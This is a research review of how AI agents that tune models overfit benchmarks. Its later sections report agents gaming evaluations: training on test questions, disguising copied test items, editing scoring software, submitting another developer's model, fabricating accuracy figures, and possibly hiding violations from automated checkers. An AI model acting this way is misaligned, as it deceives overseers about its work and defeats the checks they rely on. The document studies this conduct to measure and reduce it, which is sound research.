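Research agents that enter Kaggle competitions face a less controlled situation, in which they have labelled training data and must decide for themselves how to hold some of it back for validation. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran such agents for 24 hours on each of 22 past competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. The agents wrote programs that trained a model, estimated its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation and printed the result. Another language model extracted the score from the printed output, and the search used that score to decide which program to improve next.

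Toledo and colleagues tested a system that submitted the program with the best validation score at the end of its search. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. That is a considerable loss, given that the best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts. They called it systematic overfitting.

But picking the best of many noisy scores would produce such a gap even if no score had guided the search, so the gap doesn't show that the agents had adapted to their validation data.

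Several of the same Meta researchers returned to the question in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the main problem was how the agents scored themselves. Each program could split the data differently, so a mediocre model could win because its validation set was easy. Some programs also had errors in their scoring code.

One agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Its code stored the correct outcomes as words, but the scoring function required the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted, instead of stopping with an error. A search that selects programs by this loss will never replace that program as its best candidate. The agent hadn't cheated or overfitted, but its final submission might have been no better than chance.

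To remove these problems, the team took scoring away from the agents:

1. Before the search starts, the system splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program uses the same split.
2. The agent trains on the first part and hands in its program.
3. The system runs the program in a separate environment and scores it on the search part. The agent sees the score but never the labels.
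4. After the search, the system submits the program with the best score on the last part, which played no role in the search.

They tested this protocol on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs on each. One version of the agent used the protocol and another scored itself the old way, with the rest of the system unchanged. The results are average percentile ranks, where 100 means first place among the human entrants.

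| Length of search | With the protocol | Agents score themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In their discussion, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give somewhat smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. Both sets of gains are large compared with the standard errors, which are about 3.5 to 4.3 points for each result. The agents also improved despite having less data to train on, because the protocol reserves 20% of the labelled data.

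The protocol also nearly closed the gap that Toledo and colleagues had found. At 24 hours, the submitted programs ranked about 4 percentile points below those with the best test scores, and the gap was slightly smaller at 72 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier loss of 9 to 13 points, which was based on medals in a different set of competitions.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether the agents had overfitted to the 10% of the data used in the search. Programs chosen by their search scores kept improving on the test for the full 72 hours, whereas overfitting should have made them worse as the search went on. Choosing programs by their scores on the untouched 10% gave nearly the same results. The team concluded that noise in the evaluation, not memorisation of the data, had caused the earlier losses. They add that overfitting could still become a problem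 when agents have more computing power.

The evidence against memorisation is fairly convincing for these tasks, but the evidence that self-scoring makes agents deteriorate over time is weaker. Hambardzumyan's team describes an early peak followed by a decline, but the average rank fell only from 56.8 to 56.3 between 24 and 72 hours, which is well within the noise. Most of the difference between the two versions was already there after three hours. Bad scoring seems to have harmed the search from the beginning and then stopped it from benefiting from the extra time.

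The experiment also introduced several safeguards at once, so its results can't show which one helped most. Keeping a separate set for the final choice seems to have mattered little, since choosing by search score produced programs that were nearly as good. The remaining candidates are the fixed split, the hidden labels and the independent scoring code.

There is a good statistical reason to think the fixed split helped. Luck that all programs share doesn't change their ranking, but if each program is scored on different examples, the search is more likely to select one that happened to draw easy ones. If the errors in two programs' scores have a correlation of 0.5 on a fixed split and zero on separate splits, using a different split for each program makes the expected overstatement of the selected program's score about 40% larger.

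The dispute is therefore partly about words. A program that wins because of a lucky split is a case of selection bias, which Toledo and colleagues called overfitting and Hambardzumyan and colleagues call noise. The distinction matters in practice because a better scoring procedure can reduce noise without new data, whereas if agents had memorised the search examples, only fresh examples would show how good their models were.

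### Access, data and instructions

The experiments differ less in their conclusions than in their conditions.

| Experiment | What the agent could see | Data used to guide the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, full scores | Total scores | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | No visible overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | Whether the model improved | The same | Gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points on five tasks |
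| Bertran and colleagues, open data | Every search example and label | 200 to 5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | Overfitting at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Toledo and colleagues | All labelled data, scored by the agent's own code | Parts of the training data, chosen by the agent | 9 to 13 points fewer medals than the best possible choice |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Total scores | A fixed 10% of the labelled data | About 4 percentile points below the best possible choice |

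How much access an agent has to the search set seems to make the largest difference. An agent that sees only total scores has to learn about the search set one number at a time, and none of these agents tried an attack that would exploit those scores efficiently. If the labels are in its workspace, an agent can train on them in a single trial. The Kaggle agents in the older set-up also had the labels, but a separate test decided their result, so they had a reason to use the labels carefully.

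The effect of instructions is harder to isolate because Bertran and colleagues changed the agents' access and instructions together. Nobody knows how often their agents would have trained on the search data under the neutral prompt, which told them to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. But in the experiment with Quran recitation recordings, a paragraph about a held-out split was enough to stop the memorising. Good instructions can prevent some overfitting, but hiding the labels doesn't depend on the agent following them.

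The amount of data matters even if the agent sees only scores and behaves well. Some of the clearest failures in other experiments came from small search sets. For example, Shin's third forecasting search used 65 dates, and MIPROv2 chose instructions using 16 questions. Ordinary selection bias is enough to explain both failures.

Many language model benchmarks have a few hundred questions, so their size falls between these cases and the search sets of 5,000 or more in the reassuring experiments. None of the experiments in the table let an agent run hundreds of trials against a benchmark such as GPQA and then tested the winner on new questions of the same kind. Good results on 5,000 images don't show that the same agent would avoid overfitting to GPQA's 448 questions, where the standard error is 2.4 points for a model that gets half of them right.

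## Can a score hold up on new questions and still not mean a more capable model?

Yes, a model can learn the answer format a benchmark requires without learning much about the subject, and it will then do just as well on new questions in the same style. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents trained small language models for seven benchmarks, and the best agent raised the overall score by 15.7 points. More than a third of that gain came from function calling, where the models mainly had to learn an exact answer format. Another quarter came from a science exam on which the models rose from far below the guessing rate to about that rate.

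Only other tests of the same skill can show that gains like these are specific to the benchmark. Few researchers have run such tests on tuned systems. Some of the systems they tested improved on tasks not used in the tuning, and others got worse.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of these, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height and talent are only loosely correlated, so the tallest candidates are usually less talented than their height would suggest. A winning recipe's lead is likewise partly luck, but part of it may also come from making the model better at multiple-choice tests, which would help it on new multiple-choice questions too.

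Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the measure and the goal are correlated. Assistants that are good at calling functions are probably good at many other things, because their developers trained them for those things too. If an agent spends ten hours training a model on function calls alone, the resulting model is unlike those assistants, so we can infer little about its other abilities from its score.

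*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. An agent tuning a model for a writing benchmark might notice that the best answers are long and train the model to write more, which would make its answers longer but no more informative.

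Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of the measure, for instance by training on the test questions. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this as a future problem, because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to do it. Several agents in PostTrainBench have since done it.

Testing a model on new questions of the same kind would reveal score gains that came from luck and most of those that came from cheating, but not gains that came from getting better at the multiple-choice format, specializing in a narrow set of tasks or writing longer answers.

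How much harm this does depends on how large the misleading gains can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest possible model,

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a bell curve, the effect is weak, and recipes with higher scores are still better on average. But if ξ is occasionally enormous (in technical terms, if it has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of G), the relationship reverses at the top: among the highest-scoring recipes, a higher score goes with a lower G.

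Suppose, for example, that real skill varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the discrepancy between score and skill. Recipes that score 4 points above average are then 2 points more skilled on average, and those that score 6 points above are 3 points more skilled. Now suppose that one recipe in 100 finds a shortcut, which makes its discrepancy equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. Recipes 4 points above average are still about 1.8 points more skilled, but those 6 points above are only about 0.2 points more skilled, because a lead that large almost always comes from a shortcut. Teaching a model the right answer format can be such a shortcut, and in PostTrainBench it sometimes raised scores by far more than 20 points.

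### How PostTrainBench works

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but often doesn't answer questions properly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for good answers of its own.

PostTrainBench measures how well agents can do this second stage. Each run pairs one of seven benchmarks with one of four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B). The agent gets ten hours on one GPU, internet access and a script that scores the model on the benchmark. It has to find or write its own training data and code. It must not train on the test questions, change the scoring script or submit a different model. Another language model checks for violations, and a run that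 breaks the rules gets the base model's original score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The untrained model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent collected 203,178 training examples and filtered out any that resembled the test, but training timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. With 30,000 examples, it scored 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the language model.

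Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task. The agents can score their models on the benchmark itself, so there is no truly separate set of questions to confirm the results, and the final scores include some selection bias. But with so few versions, luck can't account for gains of tens of points.

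The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

1 / (official score − untrained score)

where the official score belongs to the post-trained versions that the models' own developers released. Each benchmark therefore counts equally in one particular sense: an agent that closes the whole gap between the untrained and the official models on any one of them gains about 6.2 points.

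In the results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, the untrained models scored 7.5% and the official ones 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. Much stronger models have come out since.

### Where the 15.7 points came from

The overall score hides large differences between benchmarks. The table shows Opus 4.6's gain on each benchmark multiplied by that benchmark's weight. The "with examples" column shows what the untrained models scored when the prompt included a few worked examples. All scores are averages over the four base models.

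| Benchmark | Untrained | With examples | Opus 4.6 | Official | Points added by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 1.3 |
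| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 15.7 |

BFCL and GPQA together accounted for about 60% of the gain. On the writing benchmark, Opus 4.6 closed less than a tenth of the gap to the official models.

Opus 4.6's result looks even weaker when compared with untrained models given worked examples. Adding a few examples to the prompt, which anyone can do, raised the untrained models' score from 7.5% to 18.1%. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher than that, but BFCL accounts for the entire lead. On the other six benchmarks combined, they did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples.

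BFCL also largely determined the ranking of the agents. If it were removed and the remaining weights were scaled up to total 100%, GPT-5.4 would move from fourth place to first with 19.4%, the same score as the untrained models with examples, and Opus 4.6 would score 18.9%. The BFCL results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change its place in the ranking.

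In each run, the agent tunes a model for one of seven benchmarks, and PostTrainBench never tests the tuned model on the other six. The final score therefore doesn't show whether any of these models is broadly capable. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, writes that the score reflects "broad post-training competence" because it covers four models and all seven benchmarks. That is a fair description of what PostTrainBench is meant to measure in the agent.

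### Learning the answer format

A base model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. After a multiple-choice question, it may write another question, discuss the topic or give an answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. All of these count as wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly. Fine-tuning on a few thousand well-formed answers teaches the model to give one answer in the expected place and then stop.

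This explains how the untrained models could score 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25%. Guessing at random but always naming one of the four options would add 3.7 points to the overall score, almost as much as the 3.8 points that Opus 4.6 gained. The average of 25.5% may still hide some knowledge, since a model that does better than chance can offset one that still gets the format wrong. In the best GPQA case that Rank and colleagues report, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's official version. A 2-point lead on 448 questions could easily be chance, though they call it a substantial gain.

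*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. GPQA also illustrates this. To rise from 8.5% to 25%, a model only has to answer in the expected format. To rise by the same amount again, from 25% to 41.5%, it has to get more of the science right. Either rise adds 3.7 points to the PostTrainBench score.

A second study suggests that much of the gain on BFCL also came from format. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same seven benchmarks with its own scoring set-up. In that set-up, the untrained Qwen3-4B got 64% on BFCL, one point more than the official version. In PostTrainBench, the same base model got 0% even with examples in the prompt. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but a difference this large suggests that the model could already work out most function calls and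 failed to write them in the required format.

Later agents have gone further. In RSI-Master, several agents run experiments in parallel and others review the evidence. It raised Qwen3-4B's unweighted average over the seven benchmarks from 28.1 to 54.5, while the best competing agent reached 46.5 and the official version of the model scored 66.5. The untrained model averages about 41.5 if we take its better score from the two studies on each benchmark, so roughly half of the 26-point improvement was available without any training. This estimate is rough because the studies scored the models differently. But on GPQA, the model RSI-Master trained reached 41%, well above both the guessing rate and the untrained model's best score of 30%. Luck in picking the best version is unlikely to explain all of that gain.

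### Why an agent beat Google at function calling

In a function-calling test, the model gets a request in ordinary language and a description of a function a program could run. If somebody asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, the model must write the weather function's name, then the right city and date. PostTrainBench uses a part of BFCL with simple calls, and accepts an answer only if the syntax is correct and every value matches exactly.

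GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's official version got 67%. The agent had ten hours on one GPU, whereas companies typically use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training. But the agent could spend all its time on function calls, while Google had to build a model that could also chat, reason, write code, use many languages and refuse dangerous requests. Rank and colleagues make the same point, and warn that the result doesn't mean agents can replace the full post-training process.

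Specialisation may not be the whole explanation. Hugging Face trained the official version of SmolLM3-3B specifically to use tools, and an agent's version still beat it by 91% to 84%. But tool use is much broader than the simple calls in this test. Cheating is also possible, because the checker detected GPT-5.1 Codex Max training on BFCL's test questions in other runs.

### When the format is worth learning

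Some of these gains are useful beyond the test. A model that can solve a problem but never states the answer clearly isn't much use, and fixing this is a large part of ordinary post-training. In function calling, the format is a large part of the skill, because a program can't run a call with a missing bracket. An agent that raises a model's score on such calls from 1.5% to 76% has made the model more useful for that job, whether or not the model interprets requests any better.

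The gain is worth less if only the benchmark uses the format, or if a few examples in the prompt would raise the score as much. By that standard, most of Opus 4.6's improvement on school maths and health advice added little beyond convenience. Its improvement on BFCL was useful, because examples in the prompt hardly helped there.

A model may also learn a narrower habit than its score suggests. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) cites IFBench, a 2025 benchmark for following instructions. Its creators found that models trained to obey a small set of checkable instructions did well on those but poorly on new ones. Following instructions is a very general skill, but the models had mostly learned the particular instructions in their training.

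### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The most direct tests of this involve agents that improve other agents by changing the software around the language model, such as its instructions, tools and memory, while leaving its parameters alone. This differs from training a model, but it carries a similar risk of benchmark-specific gains, and each change is easier to inspect.

Wang and colleagues at the company RELAI tested three optimisers on an agent running on GPT-5.5. To improve the agent, each optimiser had 200 attempts at 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and on 10 new ones, twice per task. The results for the new tasks can be calculated by subtraction from the published percentages.

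| Optimiser | 12 tasks used in tuning (24 trials) | 10 new tasks (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 solved | 10 solved |
| GEPA | 17 solved | 7 solved |
| Meta Harness | 16 solved | 14 solved |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 solved | 13 solved |

GEPA, which rewrites only the agent's instructions, improved the agent on the old tasks but seems to have made it worse on the new ones, with 7 successes rather than 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the rewritten instructions make a real decline more plausible. They had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual tasks, some with details copied from those tasks. Meta Harness instead fixed general faults, such as how the agent recognised that a command had finished.

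RELAI-VCL, Wang and colleagues' own product, rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. They suggest that this rule filters out narrow tricks. They report that RELAI-VCL transferred best, but their figure covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 used for tuning. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness did about as well without such a rule.

When the optimisers got another 200 attempts on all 22 tasks, RELAI-VCL's version rose from 32 successes in 44 trials to 34, and GEPA's rose from 24 to 32. Meta Harness's version fell from 30 to 26. GEPA's recovery shows why a high score is weak evidence of transfer to other tasks. Its instructions had grown to 195 lines by then, and nobody tested them on a third set of tasks.

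Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found clearer evidence of transfer. Their system at Weco AI let an agent rewrite the code of a research agent for eight days. Each version worked on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design, and saw only its scores on public data. The system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, chosen by their scores on private data that these versions never saw.

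The final version beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the search, and matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Some of the largest gains came on a weather-forecasting benchmark, which was unlike anything in the search. This is encouraging, but that benchmark consisted of one task with three runs per agent. More progress in the search also didn't always mean better results elsewhere, as an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

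Srikanth and colleagues also measured what they call reward hacking, though their measure is closer to what this report calls a benchmark-specific gain. The agents wrote faster versions of small GPU programs and saw how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then used the programs in training three neural networks and checked how much of the speedup remained. Across 38 combinations of program and network, the original agent failed this check in 55%, the version from step 47 in 39%, the final version in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%.

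The fall from 55% to 32% is about two standard errors if the 38 combinations are independent, and less if they aren't, so it could partly be chance. The final version's lead over the engineers' agent is only three combinations. We also don't know which rewrite helped. The system had added a reminder that the score would be based on private data, which may have encouraged more general solutions. It had also added a rule against picking lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the searches, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

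RSI-Master also improved Qwen3-4B on all 13 further benchmarks, in fields such as law, medicine and physics, and beat the official version on seven. On a set of law exams, its tuned model scored 32.2% and the official version 16.1%. But Du and colleagues ran a separate search for each benchmark, so although the method clearly works in many fields, these results don't show whether a model trained for one benchmark gets better at anything else.

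### What a tuned model can lose

Training a model for one task can damage its other abilities, because the same parameters serve all of them. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, measured this without a tuning agent, but plain fine-tuning, the method they start from, is also the one that agents in PostTrainBench nearly always use. They trained two models with about 4 billion parameters on records of agents fixing software bugs. Then they tested them on 89 software bugs and on three other benchmarks. A model got three attempts at each question and needed to succeed once. These are the numbers of successes for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

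| Training method | Software bugs (of 89) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) | BFCL (of 200) | LiveCodeBench (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the original | 16 | 133 | 83 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning in limited steps | 12 | 125 | 108 | 88 |
| PG-SFT | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model to fix 13 more bugs but cut the model's function-calling score by more than half. The other model, Qwen3.5-4B, fixed 5 more bugs, which could be chance, and got 18 fewer questions right on GPQA Diamond, 11 fewer on BFCL and 12 fewer on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

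Such losses aren't an unavoidable price of specialising. PG-SFT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains hard on some parts of a record and gently on others. At each step in the record, it asks how much easier the words become to predict once the original model knows which action comes next. Suppose the original model gives the recorded words a probability of 40%, and 70% when it gets a hint about the action. The hint has then supplied 0.3 of a possible 0.6, so the training strength α is 0.5. The new model learns to match

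(1 − α) × the original model's probabilities + α × the recorded answer

so it stays close to the original wherever the words depend more on the writer's habits than on the action. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B fixed as many bugs as with plain fine-tuning and lost at most one question on any of the other tests.

The average strength doesn't seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a constant strength of 0.35, about the same as PG-SFT's average, the model fixed 50 bugs instead of 59 and did worse on GPQA Diamond, though better on LiveCodeBench. They tested only small models and made few training runs, so some of these differences may be noise, but the halving of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's BFCL score is much too large to be noise.

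A tuning agent's choice between these methods would depend on which benchmarks its score included. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PG-SFT averages 55.6% across all four benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for plain fine-tuning. An agent scored only on the number of bugs fixed would choose plain fine-tuning, which fixed 31 bugs to PG-SFT's 27, and its score would not reflect the damage to function calling.

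## How often do agents break the rules to raise the score?

Measured rates range from zero to more than half of all runs, depending on the agent, the task and what counts as a violation. On PostTrainBench, where the rules forbade training on test questions, an automatic checker raised 12 flags in 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and none in runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) hid a shortcut in the data, and its judges classed 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as reward hacking, the usual term for getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend.

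### When honest training stalls

PostTrainBench resets a run to the untrained model's score if the checker catches a violation. Suppose that more honest training would add 5 points to a model's score and training on the test questions would add 80. Cheating would still give the higher score on average unless the checker caught about 94% of cases. The reset is no penalty for an agent whose honest training has not raised the score.

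PostTrainBench's instructions don't mention the penalty, so its agents can't have worked this out in detail. But some of the violations that Rank and colleagues describe followed hours of failure. In one case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a small model for the creative-writing benchmark, whose scoring script needs a paid OpenAI service. The agent was allowed to use the service only for scoring. After two and a half hours, it noted that using the service to generate training data was forbidden, and switched to public data. By the seventh hour, several training attempts had produced garbled text, and the agent used the service to generate data after all.

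Rank and colleagues think the agent could probably no longer see the restriction, because a long session exceeds the amount of text a language model can process at once. If so, the agent lost track of the rule rather than deciding to break it. That explanation doesn't fit Kimi K2.5, which submitted the developers' own finished version of Qwen3-1.7B after its attempts to train the model had failed, and explained this in a note in its code. The audit found no other substitute models.

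*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested more systematically whether harder work leads to more shortcuts. Thirteen models did multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one job, a model had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. In another job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model, but it made up plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty model file.

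Each job had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and more checks. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps in the hard version and 12 in the standard one.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
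| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The samples were small, so any one of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13. A longer job gives a model more opportunities to find a shortcut. That might fully explain the increases for o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose exploit rates grew by less than the number of steps did, but it can't easily explain the sixfold rise for DeepSeek-V3.

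A longer test reduces statistical overfitting, but it doesn't prevent this problem. Luck adds less to a winning score as the test gets longer, but an agent can load 10,000 test questions as easily as 100, and an edited scoring script works on a test of any length. New questions would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but Kimi's substitute would do well on them too, because it really is a better model, though not one the agent trained.

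### What the PostTrainBench audit found

PostTrainBench's agents had internet access, so they could easily get the test questions. After each run, a separate GPT-5.1 Codex agent checked the code for violations.

Among a group of newly tested agents, Rank and colleagues report 23 contamination flags, spread over five agents. The agents had used test material in four ways:

- Some loaded the test set and trained on it directly. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times, and a comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose.
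- Some copied test questions into their own scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the copied functions but kept their logic and tests.
- Some studied the test and wrote training examples to match. Opus 4.6 went through the function-calling questions its model had failed, and Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health benchmark.
- Some used a public dataset that already contained test questions. Opus 4.6 trained on a collection of programming exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval.

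Opus 4.6's 12 flags amount to one for every seven runs, but eight were on HumanEval, where the agent had only 12 runs, three with each of the four base models. None of the flags involved the base model SmolLM3-3B. So if each flag belongs to a different run, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other base models and in four of its 72 runs on other benchmarks. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may cheat selectively, depending on how trainable a model seems, but they have no direct evidence of the agent's reasons.

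The penalty for these flags probably explains part of Opus 4.6's weak result in programming. It averaged 24.7% on HumanEval, which is lower than the untrained models scored with a few examples in the prompt, but that average counts each flagged run at the untrained model's score.

### Targeted training, contamination and honest mistakes

Training on the whole test set to overfit is a clear violation, and so is submitting somebody else's model. Copying questions under new names is at least as bad, because it also makes the violation harder to find.

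Other cases may be honest mistakes. The public copy of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and in its 12 BFCL runs the problem affected three of the four base models. An agent can also use a public dataset without knowing that some of its exercises come from a benchmark. The resulting scores are invalid, but such cases are poor evidence that an agent is willing to cheat.

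The hardest cases to judge are those in which an agent studies its model's failures and then writes training data to fix them. Engineers routinely do this and call it error analysis. PostTrainBench's rule forbids training on test questions, but the checker's instructions allow an agent to view test questions and to train on similar material that doesn't overlap with the test. An agent that reads a failed question and then writes new exercises on the same weakness doesn't clearly violate the rule or the instructions, though Rank and colleagues count such cases as contamination.

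Suppose a model fails a request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo because it writes the date in the wrong order. If the agent adds a thousand varied function calls with correctly written dates to the training data, the model should also do better on new questions that involve dates, but if it adds fifty rewordings of the Oslo request, the model mostly learns the answer to one test question. A reasonable way to separate legitimate training data from training on the test is to ask whether the agent would have written much the same examples if the benchmark had contained different questions of the same kind. The fifty rewordings would fail this check, while the thousand function calls would pass it and at worst produce a gain specific to the benchmark.

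That question is hard to answer from an agent's code, so some researchers set a stricter rule. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) reserves questions, answers, solutions and grading criteria, along with any "transformations of them", for evaluation. Its agents may not use this material even to diagnose a model's weaknesses or to prompt another model for training data. The rule clearly forbids what Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did. It also rules out useful error analysis on the test, though an agent can still do that analysis on a separate search set. Much of the ambiguity in PostTrainBench arises because it has no such set, so the questions that guide the agent also determine its final score.

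### Do abler agents break the rules more often?

Rank and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. They argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and that violations will become harder to detect as agents improve. Opus 4.6's violations include some of the more sophisticated ones, such as the renamed functions.

The results give this argument little support. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind Opus 4.6, and had no flags. GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both broke the rules but scored only about 10%, barely above the untrained models.

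Opus 4.6 also had more opportunities to break the rules. It had 84 runs over three full rounds of the benchmark, while the less capable agents had one round of 28. The three flagged agents other than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had about ten flags in total. If each had one round, that is about ten flags in 84 runs, or 12%, compared with 14% for Opus 4.6. This difference is too small to show a link between ability and rule-breaking.

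The checker may also have missed violations or raised false alarms. Rank and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how often it happened. The checker was instructed to count unclear cases of overlap as forbidden, but also to report no contamination if the arguments against outweighed those for. It ran on an OpenAI model, and an OpenAI agent had the fewest flags after Gemini. This could reflect favouritism, but Prasad and colleagues tested for such bias in their own judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and found no significant effect. A more worrying possibility is that a very capable agent could hide its violations from the checker, in which case the flags would understate the problem where it is worst.

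Ability and cheating aren't linked in Thaman's results either. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the highest share of standard jobs (88.5%) and had no detected exploits, while o3 came second (87.9%) and had an exploit rate of 11.8%.

How developers train a model may matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But it fits an observation by NIST, the US standards institute, that AI developers began to run into reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as programming.

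### How the rules changed

PostTrainBench's rules are partly a response to earlier violations. When Rank and colleagues used simpler instructions, a Codex agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given. The researchers then made the instructions more explicit and added the automatic checker. They also restricted the use of the OpenAI service, which made violations of that kind much rarer, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max still broke the restriction.

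Agents then found a gap in the scoring set-up. Before the scoring script sends a question to a model, it wraps the text in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with one template, then discovered that the script used another. It relabelled its model as a different type so that the script would pick the template used in training. This is a borderline case, because the agent made the test fit its training without giving the model any answers, and it disclosed the trick in its final message. According to the project's changelog, Rank and colleagues reran the affected runs of five agents in March 2026 to correct for edited templates.

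Explicit rules seem to help on this benchmark. Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench's HumanEval task with a Claude agent four times under the original rules, and it never cheated. When they removed the four rules against specific forms of cheating, it cheated in four of five runs, and the models from those four runs scored between 70% and 99% after two to four hours. With the rules in place, the best model reached 68% after ten hours.

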